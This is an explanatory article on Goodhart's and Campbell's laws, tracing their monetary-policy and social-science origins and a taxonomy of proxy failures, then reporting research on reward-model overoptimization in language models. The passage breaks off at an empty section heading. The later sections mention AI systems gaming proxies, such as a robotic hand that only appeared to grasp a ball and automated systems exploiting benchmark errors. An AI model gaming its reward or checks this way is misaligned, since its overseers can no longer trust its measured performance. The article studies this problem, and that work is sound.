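# Goodhart's Law and Campbell's Law When AI Systems Interact with Other Optimizers

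## The two laws and what they originally said

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become a poor guide once someone uses it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, in a paper about monetary policy. Campbell's law, from the same decade, is the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell's argument that using a number to make public decisions corrupts both the number and the activity it is meant to measure. AI researchers have taken up both laws because the designers of AI systems can rarely write down exactly what they want. They instead train or instruct a system to maximize something measurable, and when the system maximizes that measure hard, the measure diverges from what they want. The simplest case has one system and one measure, but real systems share their measures with rival AI systems, firms, regulators and members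 of the public, all with their own aims.

### Goals, proxies and optimizers

*Goodhart's law or duck shoving* (Young, 2025) gives an everyday example from hospital waiting lists, where surgical departments have to meet a six-month limit. If a patient hasn't had surgery when the six months run out, the department sends them back to the specialist for reassessment. This restarts the six-month count, so the department's statistics meet the limit even though the patient is still waiting.

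The goal, written G, is what the health service wants, which here is timely surgery. The proxy or metric, written M, is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the share of patients whose recorded wait is under six months. An optimizer, such as the surgical department, is anything that selects actions or states for a high score on some measure. The regulator, perhaps a health ministry, chooses the metric and selects or rewards by it. Optimization pressure is the strength of that selection. It is weak if the figure only appears in an annual report and strong if a manager's job depends on it.

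Suppose one department operates on 95 of every 100 patients within six months and another on only 60. If both record waiting times accurately, M is 95 for the first and 60 for the second, and the ministry can see which department needs help. If both restart the clock for every patient they have not reached, both report 100. No patient has had surgery any sooner, and the ministry can no longer tell the two departments apart. This weakening of the statistical relation between M and G under optimization is the Goodhart effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same two letters and models rising pressure by keeping only the cases where M exceeds some value m, raising m, and checking whether M and G still move together. In this example, M and G do not move together among departments that report more than 99.

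In machine learning, a trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes those values little by little so that the outputs score better on some measure. Often that measure is a reward, a number attached to each output or action, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, taking actions such as running code or sending messages and reacting to the results. The training process is an optimizer, and the finished agent can be another. The reward is a proxy, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, argues that the danger comes from whatever the proxy omits, because optimization will reduce an unmeasured good by any amount for a tiny gain in the measured one.

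### Goodhart's remark

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that when he arrived at the Bank of England in 1968, almost no one else there knew the recent monetary theory. The monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, wanted central banks to pay far more attention to the quantity of money. A crucial question in the dispute was whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates, was predictable. If this relation is stable, the money stock can indicate where incomes are heading. The Bank asked Goodhart to test it on British data, and in 1970 he and Andrew Crockett reported that it looked quite stable, both for narrow money and for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits.

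The Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since if the relation was stable, interest rates alone should be enough to control the money supply. The reform came in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation for broad money had failed within a couple of years of being estimated, though the one for narrow money held up.

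Goodhart puts much of the blame on the reform. Banks, now free to compete, offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the proceeds straight back. This enlarges the money stock without funding any spending. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead, and Goodhart concedes that policy was much too weak.

Demand-for-money equations also performed badly across most of the developed world between 1972 and 1974, and the worst was almost always the equation for the aggregate that the central bank had made its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law, that "any observed statistical regularity" would "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The bank, which printed his paper on British monetary management in 1976, identifies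 it as the first reference to the law. Goodhart's memoir gives a second version, that when a government "seeks to rely on a previously observed statistical regularity" for control, "that regularity will collapse".

He did not mean it very seriously. The memoir calls it a "jocular footnote", and in a later piece titled *Goodhart's law* he describes it as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited empirical observation. He also explains there that each country tended to choose as its target the aggregate that had tracked incomes most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely where the aggregate was the target. "Target" is slightly strong for the early part of the period, since central banks began publishing numerical ranges only in 1974. An oil shock, high inflation and a property bust would have damaged the relations anyway. Choosing the aggregate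 with the best past fit would also have led to a decline, because part of any best fit is luck. But that decline should only bring the chosen aggregate back to the level of the others, and Goodhart's point was that it did worse than they did.

A cleaner case came five years after the joke. Margaret Thatcher's government made a target for broad money central to its economic strategy, although the Bank warned that the relation was not reliable enough for this. A scheme nicknamed the corset was then restraining the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and banks had learned to avoid it by keeping business off their books. When the government removed the corset in the summer of 1980, that business returned to the books. Goodhart and his colleagues had forecast that broad money would rise by a little over 2% for the month, but it rose by nearly 5%. Incomes did not surge in the same way, either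 then or during the next few years of fast monetary growth.

Argy, Brennan and Stevens reviewed monetary targets across countries and found that central banks frequently missed them and that most had changed the targeted aggregate at least once by the mid-1980s. A Canadian central banker remarked, "We did not leave the monetary aggregates; they left us." Goodhart credits the line to John Crow in one place and to Gerald Bouey in another.

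Most people now quote the law in a different form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's study of the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability in 1996, and that her version is shorter and more general than Goodhart's. It is also blunter, because it treats a measure as either good or spoiled. Goodhart's sentence includes "pressure" and "tend to", so it leaves room for a measure that degrades a little under light use. Her paper's larger complaint, that audit has "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits", is closer to Campbell than to Goodhart.

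### Campbell's two laws

Campbell worked on evaluation research, the study of whether social programmes achieve anything. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, suggested thinking of official statistics as something like votes, since figures such as the unemployment rate had become a regular part of political decisions. This led him to what he called "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States. As people rely more on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the pressure to corrupt it grows, and so does its tendency to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should be monitoring.

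Campbell refers to "these two laws" in his next sentence, although later writers treat them as one. One predicts that the indicator will become less accurate, and the other that the activity it tracks will get worse. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Campbell's first example is only about accuracy. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count, while the census had few and anyone could have evaded them. Yet people trusted the census and not the vote count, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had used the census so little that for decades they neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each census. The risk of corruption depended on how much was at stake in the number, and the safeguards did not make up for it.

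Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, illustrate both laws. Campbell took the example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Suppose a district records 100 burglaries and solves 20, a rate of 20%. If officers leave 20 unsolved complaints off the books, the rate rises to 20 out of 80, or 25%. If a burglar they caught in the act then confesses to 12 old cases, it rises to 32 out of 80, or 40%, though the police have caught nobody new. Omitting complaints damages only the statistic, but the confessions also damage justice, because the more burglaries the burglar admits to, the lighter his sentence. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

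In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. They taught the answers to items on the final test. An outside evaluator caught them, which is partly why Campbell wanted such evaluators built into any system of indicators. The contractors replied that the agreed goal *was* a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but Campbell reports that people were still debating whether it was acceptable to drill pupils on similar items from other tests. He thought test scores can be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value and distort the teaching when they become its goal. The contractors' defence has a close counterpart in machine learning, where the training procedure defines success only by the reward.

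Soviet factories required no falsification at all. Drawing on the Western literature about Soviet industry, Campbell lists three indices that had been useful summaries of output until planners made them official goals. Under a target for monetary value, factories made a single product to avoid the interruption of retooling. Under a target for weight, a nail factory would make its largest nails, and under a target for the number of items its smallest. Every figure could be perfectly accurate while the country ran short of the nails it needed. (The nails are Campbell's illustration of the pattern; he names no particular factory.)

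A more careful metric does not solve the problem by itself either. During the Vietnam War, the American military replaced its inflated estimates of enemy casualties with a stricter count of bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge units by this count, and having bodies to count became a military objective. Campbell connects this pressure to the massacre at My Lai.

### How the laws differ

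In Goodhart's and Campbell's evidence, the damage came from using a number to control or decide something, not from measuring it. Economists tracked both narrow and broad money, but in Britain only the relation for broad money, the Bank's main gauge, broke down. Census officials counted Chicago's residents for decades without corrupting the count. These cases do not support some later accounts, which describe Goodhart's law as a claim about measurement. Parker, in *Goodhart's Law*, defines it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

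The economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique, and it supplies a mechanism that Goodhart's quip lacked. The statistical relations that economists estimate are by-products of people's decisions. Those decisions depend on the policy in force, so a new policy changes the relations. One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation and output. Firms mistake part of an unexpected general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own product, and they produce more. With illustrative numbers:

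output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

When people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output 1% above trend. An economist looking at past data would see a reliable tradeoff between inflation and output. But if the government uses that tradeoff and aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, the bracketed term falls to zero, and output returns to trend with inflation permanently two points higher. The tradeoff disappears because people update their forecasts, even though nobody has cheated or tried to influence a statistic.

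Goodhart has said that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, which is that people will change their behaviour when an authority changes how it controls them. He considers his law somewhat broader, because authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to hit it. They may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation of the result by those they regulate, in which case the regulator is also optimizing the proxy.

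Campbell's law is probably older than Goodhart's. Jeff Rodamar argued for this in 2018, tracing versions of Campbell's law back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two as independent discoveries, with Campbell's the earlier. Concern about the harmful effects of performance measures is older than either law, and Campbell himself cites a 1956 essay on the subject.

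The difference in content matters more for AI. Chan writes in *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* that Goodhart's law is about the value of a measure, while Campbell's is about the social pressure and corruption that a measure causes. Campbell's wording assumes that people notice what a number is for and respond to it. Goodhart's mentions a regularity and pressure placed on it for control, but no second party, even though banks and borrowers caused much of what prompted it. Taken literally, his sentence also covers a program that tries a million engineering designs in simulation and keeps the one with the highest score. The winning design can still fail when built, even though no one involved has a reason to deceive.

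## Four ways a measure fails when one system optimizes it

A search through a million simulated designs can go wrong for several unrelated reasons, even if nobody cheats. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, described four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a 2017 blog post, and called them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The adversarial kind needs a second agent with its own aims, so only the other three apply to a single optimizer. A few months later, Manheim and Garrabrant formalized the scheme and split the extremal kind in two, which brings the single-optimizer failures to four. In a comment on *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the scheme, Manheim wrote that every multi-agent failure is one of the single-agent kinds, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

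In this frame, a system can be in any state in a set S. A state s might be one applicant for a job, one design for a wing or one setting of a model's parameters. Each state has a true worth to the regulator, G(s), and a score, M(s). The regulator cannot work out G(s), so it picks a cutoff c and admits only the states with M(s) ≥ c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure. Real selection often works differently, for instance by making high-scoring states more likely without excluding the rest, or by producing each generation from the highest scorers in the last. Manheim and Garrabrant use a cutoff because it is enough to show the basic dynamics.

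### Noise in the measure

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the score contains some error:

M = G + noise

Selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise. Suppose a firm scores job applicants by interview. G is an applicant's ability and the noise is luck on the day. The two are independent, and each follows the standard normal curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected ability of someone who scores m is then:

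expected G = m × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, and luck accounts for the other 2 points. About one applicant in 430 scores 4 or more. If the firm hires all of them, their average score is 4.4 and their average ability is 2.2.

More noise makes the shortfall larger. The table keeps the selection equally strict throughout, with a cutoff that one applicant in 430 reaches.

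| Variance of noise | Score at the cutoff | Expected G at that score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6.32 | 1.26 | 5.06 |

A noisier interview therefore produces hires who look better on paper and are worse at the job.

Selection still helps, because the average applicant has an ability of 0 and a hire's expected ability rises with their score. If noise is the only problem, the firm should hire the top scorer, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* also recommends. However, the top scorer is seldom the best applicant. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The ten will mostly be near average in conscientiousness.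 About eleven of the 500 should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and those eleven will be richer than a typical member of the ten. Picking one of the ten is still better than picking one of the 500 at random, because nobody knows in advance who the eleven are.

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when every individual estimate is unbiased. The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* reports their figures: with three options the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with thirty options by about 2. (These figures are for options that are in fact equally good, so the whole of the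 winner's lead is error.)

### Whether noise counts as Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is not what Goodhart meant. Height helps in basketball but does not decide who is best, so a coach who picks purely by height will miss the best player. But height was an imperfect guide before the coach used it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. It is still a good measure, and no regularity has collapsed. The paper favors reserving Goodhart's name for losses beyond this ordinary estimation error.

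Goodhart's evidence favours the critique, since noise cannot explain why the targeted monetary aggregates did worse than the others. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published similar work independently of Smith and Winkler, also treats the problem as one of estimation. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman writes that the optimizer overestimates how well its decisions will turn out but does not make bad ones.

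Part of the dispute is about which statistical relation has to weaken. In the interview example, the rule that expected ability is half the score holds at every score, including those above the cutoff. But the correlation between score and ability falls from 0.71 among all applicants to 0.27 among those who score 4 or more, because their scores lie close together while their abilities still vary widely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* proves that when the goal and error are normally distributed, the correlation among the selected states falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, while the expected goal keeps rising without limit. The paper calls this combination "benign". Errors that produce extreme values more often than the normal curve can be much less benign. So regressional error is a Goodhart effect only if the relation that has to weaken is the correlation, rather than the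 rule for predicting G from M. The critique concedes that the correlation falls but doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind.

Manheim and Garrabrant have a better reason to keep the category, which is that every inexact metric fails this way. The firm in the example suffers two separate losses. The first is that it expected an ability of 4 and got 2, which it can avoid by halving every score to estimate ability. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction of this kind, which combines each estimate with what was known about the options beforehand. But halving every score leaves the applicants in the same order, so the firm hires the same people. If it could see ability directly and were equally selective, a hire right at the cutoff would have an ability of 2.83 instead of 2. That difference of 0.83 is the second loss, and only a better interview would reduce it.

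*AISC team report*, a 2023 account of work on milder forms of optimization, makes the same point about an ideal agent that knows exactly how uncertain it should be. Its choice may still turn out badly, but the agent could not have chosen better with what it knew. The error therefore sets a minimum loss for a given measure, and the extremal and causal mechanisms add to it. Calling this minimum loss "Goodhart's law" stretches the term, but an analysis that left it out would wrongly attribute it to the other mechanisms.

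### Beyond the range of the evidence

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves the system into states unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Among ordinary people, those who are taller tend to be better at basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Noise doesn't explain why height fails to predict basketball ability in his case, because a tape measure would have given his height correctly.

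In one form of this failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the measure comes from a model that is too simple. Suppose a farmer tries 0, 1 and 2 bags of fertilizer on similar fields and harvests 0, 9 and 16 extra sacks of grain. The true relation is the curve G(s) = 10s − s², where s is the number of bags, but the farmer fits the best straight line, M(s) = 8s + 1/3. The line is within two-thirds of a sack of every trial result, and its correlation with the harvest is 0.997. The farmer then uses it to decide how much fertilizer to buy.

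| Bags | Extra sacks predicted (M) | Extra sacks harvested (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.3 | 16 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 25 |
| 8 | 64.3 | 16 |
| 10 | 80.3 | 0 |

Raising the cutoff on M from 16 to 40 improves the harvest. Each increase beyond 40 reduces it, and at ten bags the line predicts a record harvest even though the fertilizer adds nothing. The same problem occurs in machine learning when a programmer omits a formula's higher-order terms (here −s²) because they have little effect in the data. Selecting on the simplified formula then favors the region where those terms are large.

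The other form is a change of regime. The measure may be perfectly accurate over the whole observed range, but a different process takes over beyond some threshold a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a
G = M + y when M > a

Let a be 10, x be 0 and y be −8. Up to a score of 10, M equals G. When M reaches 11, G drops to 3, and M has to exceed 18 before G rises above its earlier peak of 10. In the fertilizer case, a more careful analyst could have found the curve from the three original trials, since three exact points are enough to determine it. Here, data from below the threshold contains no information about y, however much we collect.

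The jump can also go upwards. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a reading near the top of its scale goes with more damage than the usual relation implies. Their other example is a formula relating wind speed to height. It is correct within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, but fails above it because the relation changes there, even if the instruments are accurate.

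A limit on resources can create a threshold too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth works through a case with two goods, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The goal is their total, x + y, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Only x is easy to measure, so x is the proxy. Both goods start at 3, for a total of 6. There are spare resources at first, so raising x alone lifts the total to about 6.6. A regulator who watched only this stretch would see the proxy and the goal rise together. Once x passes about 3.6, the spare resources are gone and raising x further requires lowering y. At x = 4 the total is back to 6. At the highest possible x, about 4.25, y has fallen to zero and the total is 4.25. This happens even though nothing in the model is uncertain and no measurement is wrong.

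Correcting for past errors helps much less here than it does with noise. The firm can learn to halve its interview scores because it has a record of earlier hires to compare them with. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that this sort of calibration, adjusting estimates until past errors show no pattern, largely deals with regressional error but not extremal error, because extreme values have little or no record. Being explicit about uncertainty does not solve the problem either, since Bayesian methods usually guarantee good results only if one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. A farmer who divides belief among a thousand straight lines will never arrive at the curve. *AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the data, so the optimizer relies most on its prior assumptions in the cases where it has little data to check them.

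### Acting on the system instead of choosing from it

Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to change something, whereas the noise failures and most of the extremal ones can happen when it only picks among states that already exist. Garrabrant imagines a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. Picking someone from a basketball team is a good way to find a tall person, but putting someone on the team doesn't make them taller. This gives a test for the category, because a causal failure disappears if the regulator looks for a state that already has a high M instead of forcing M up.

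An intervention's effect on the measure depends on which variable it changes. It may change a shared cause of M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. Call that skill X, and let each score be X plus an independent error, where X and both errors have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between the scores is then 0.5. If the teacher drills test technique until every pupil has X = 3, the average on both tests rises from 0 to 3, and the correlation falls to zero because the pupils' scores now differ only by the independent errors. The intervention itself did no harm, since the pupils did better on both tests, but the school can no longer use the first test to predict which pupils will do better on the second. In a real class, pupils would still differ in other abilities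 that affect both tests, so the correlation would fall less.

The regulator may instead act on an intermediary, a step in the causal chain from G to M. An infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. Aspirin lowers the temperature, so the reading returns to normal while the infection continues, and the doctor can no longer learn anything about the infection from the thermometer. In the crudest case the regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who improves a class's grades by rewriting them. If the teacher rewrites only some of them, the grades keep part of their value as a measure.

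A regulator can get the causes wrong without producing a causal failure. It may believe that G affects M directly when an intermediate step lies between them and adds error. As long as the regulator only selects, the result is a worse case of noise, or an extremal failure if the intermediate step behaves differently at high values.

Causal failure can also occur when the regulator is right about the relation it observed. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. The model may be entirely correct at first, but a large number of windmills in one area slows the wind enough to make it false. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) calls causal failure "always a mistake of understanding", which seems to contradict this. Both claims can be true if the planner understands the existing wind but not how the windmills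 will change it. Manheim's example in that paper is a campaign to kill birds that eat crops, when the birds also eat the insects that eat crops.

Garrabrant and Manheim have differed on how much causal errors matter for AI. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example and considered these errors easy to avoid. That is reasonable for a program that picks the best of several algorithms by their test scores, since picking an algorithm does not change how well it performs. Manheim thought causal errors were harder to prevent through caution than the other kinds, because it is difficult to work out what causes what, even with experiments. He also expected them to appear mainly after deployment, since developers specify test environments closely and usually choose which actions a system may take. Manheim's view fits current AI agents better, because an agent that runs code and sends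 messages changes its surroundings at nearly every step.

### Choosing a windy site and building on it

An offshore wind farm can suffer from noise and intervention at once. Suppose a developer surveys many sites where the wind averages 9 metres per second. The sites' true wind speeds and the survey errors each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best-looking site has an estimated wind speed of 11, 2 above the average. As with the job applicants, half of that lead is probably error, so the expected true speed is 10.

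The developer then covers the site with turbines. Akhtar, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating deployment of offshore wind energy alter wind climate...*, simulated ten years of North Sea weather with and without the existing and planned wind farms. The farms reduced the average wind speed within them by as much as 18 to 20%. An 18% reduction would lower the developer's site from 10 to 8.2, below the 9 of an average site without turbines. The survey was still worth doing, because the same farm on an average site would have ended up with 7.4.

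Satellite measurements confirm the slowing, but not the exact figure. Li, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Long-range near-surface wake signatures of offshore wind farm clusters...*, examined more than 7,000 radar images of over 60 farms in Europe and Asia. In the areas of slowed air downwind of the farms, the wind 10 metres above the sea was on average 12.4% weaker. That height is well below the turbines' hubs.

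The two losses need different remedies. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one measure and then estimating the result with another whose errors are independent. A second survey of the winning site would provide that other measure, and on average it would lower the estimate from 11 to 10. It could not detect the further drop to 8.2, because the wind at the site does blow at 10 until the turbines start turning.

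## Proxy failure in machine learning: theorems and measurements

A company that trains a language model relies on proxies at several stages, because nothing directly measures whether an answer is helpful, honest and correct.

### Where proxies enter an AI system

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it to give answers that people prefer. Paying people to judge every answer would cost too much, so the developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would choose. The reward model's score becomes M. Where a result can be checked, developers often use an automatic grader instead, such as a program that runs tests on code or another language model that acts as a judge. Developers also compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which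 are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and keep the versions that score best. Once the model is in use, the user's instruction is also a proxy, since someone who asks an agent to make all the tests pass usually wants working software.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the evaluator as a component of any system that automates research, and as the component most exposed to gaming because the system optimizes against it directly. Some of these systems rewrite their own code and keep changes that raise a benchmark score, so an error in the benchmark can affect the next version of the system as well as its current output.

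Even with a perfect measure, training would not produce a model that fully maximizes it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* lists three reasons: the model may be unable to represent the best behaviour, the training examples are finite, and the search stops before it finds the optimum. A vision model that has mostly seen insects on leaves may learn to treat leaves as a sign of an insect, even if every label in its training data is correct.

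### Where more optimization stops helping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurement of this problem, made with models of the GPT-3 generation. It studied how G changes as optimization pushes M up. Measuring G directly would have taken too many human judgments, so the researchers replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Comparing a proxy's scores with the gold model's showed exactly how far the proxy had gone wrong.

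The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization pressure. Gao and his colleagues measured the pressure by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n selection it is:

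KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − βd)

The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

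| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten answers are enough to get most of the available gain. Going from 148 answers to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and reduces the gain by a third. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer without a gold model would see only improvement.

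The researchers chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself on the proxy's scores. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time as d × (α − β ln d), but both the rise and the fall took much more KL. KL is therefore a poor way to compare the pressure that different methods apply. Proxies did better when they were larger or had more training data, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they barely beat chance. Larger language models gained less from the process, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

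In the job interviews, luck reduced the benefit of selection but never reversed it, so similar noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which selection picks answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may still give longer answers higher scores at lengths where the extra text no longer helps.

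The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out errors in human judgment, which can matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it.

### What later studies changed

Some newer methods train directly on the human comparisons, without building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't remove the proxy, because the language model still learns from a limited sample of preferences.

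How much a larger sample helps was unclear in 2022. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on anything from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and, for each one, looked for the n up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold score. With C as the number of comparisons, the height of the peak followed:

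peak gain = a + b × √(ln C)

This formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no errors, and roughly 95 to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of them. For the smallest proxy, an ordinary logarithm fit about as well.

Under either formula, data has steeply diminishing returns. If going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 improves the peak by a certain amount, a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons under the square-root formula, or 150 million under the ordinary logarithm.

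Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a normal curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pC))

Here σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the logarithm, more pressure cannot raise this limit. With the ideal proxy in the proof, the gold score levels off at high pressure but doesn't decline, because the proxy's score for each answer is the best possible estimate from the comparisons. Scarce data alone therefore explains the ceiling. The gold score falls only if the proxy also systematically overrates some answers, as a reward model does when it extrapolates from length.

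### Harmless, useless and harmful proxies

Whether strong optimization helps or hurts depends heavily on how often the measure makes very large errors, which statisticians describe by the tail of the error's distribution. A normal distribution has a light tail, so extreme values are very rare, while a heavy tail makes them much more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this tail determines whether over-optimization is merely useless or harmful.

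*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* builds on this work and distinguishes four outcomes as the cutoff on M rises:

- **No Goodhart effect:** M and G remain correlated, and the expected goal approaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** as with the interview scores, the correlation fades to zero but the expected goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
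- **Strong:** the expected goal falls to its minimum.

A faulty grader illustrates the difference. Suppose a model writes many programs whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The grader scores each program at its true quality, except that a bug gives 100 points to one program in a thousand. In one version, the bug affects programs at random, so their average quality is 0. In the other, it affects only broken programs with a quality of −3. The table shows the average true quality of the programs that pass each cutoff.

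| Cutoff on the score | No bug | Bug strikes at random | Bug strikes broken programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.1 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

At a cutoff of 2, the bug hardly matters, because good programs far outnumber those that pass because of the bug. At a cutoff of 5, nearly every program that passes has triggered the bug. If the bug strikes at random, selection takes a lot of effort and yields only ordinary programs. If it strikes broken programs, the developer would have done much better to pick a program at random.

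The theorems follow the same pattern. When the error is independent of the goal and only the goal has a heavy tail, there is no Goodhart effect, because a very high score most likely reflects a very good state. When both tails are light, the effect is benign. When only the error has a heavy tail, the effect is weak but worsens as the error's tail gets heavier. When both tails are heavy, the result depends on which is heavier.

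Whether the error is independent of the goal matters as much as how heavy the error's tail is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* constructs a case in which the goal averages 1 over all states, but large errors mostly occur where it is close to zero, its lowest possible value. If the chance of an error larger than x shrinks as 1/x², the goal averages about 0.0001 among states with a proxy score over 100. If the chance shrinks faster, as 1/x³, that average falls to about 0.000001. The lighter tail does more damage here because an error of that size is so unlikely that it occurs only where the goal is almost exactly zero. A developer who made large errors rarer without checking where the remaining ones occur could therefore get a worse result at the same cutoff.

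The harm the strong form can do depends on how low G can fall. In this construction G cannot fall below zero, but if the best-of-n curve held at every distance, the gold score would fall without limit.

Ordinary testing reveals little about the tail. A developer who checked 100 randomly chosen programs by hand would have a 90% chance of never seeing the one-in-a-thousand bug. *Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is too strong as a general claim, because the 2022 formula correctly predicted the gold score far beyond the data used to fit it. But fitting the formula required gold scores, and a developer who had those for the real goal would not need a proxy.

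### How much a fixed objective has to convey

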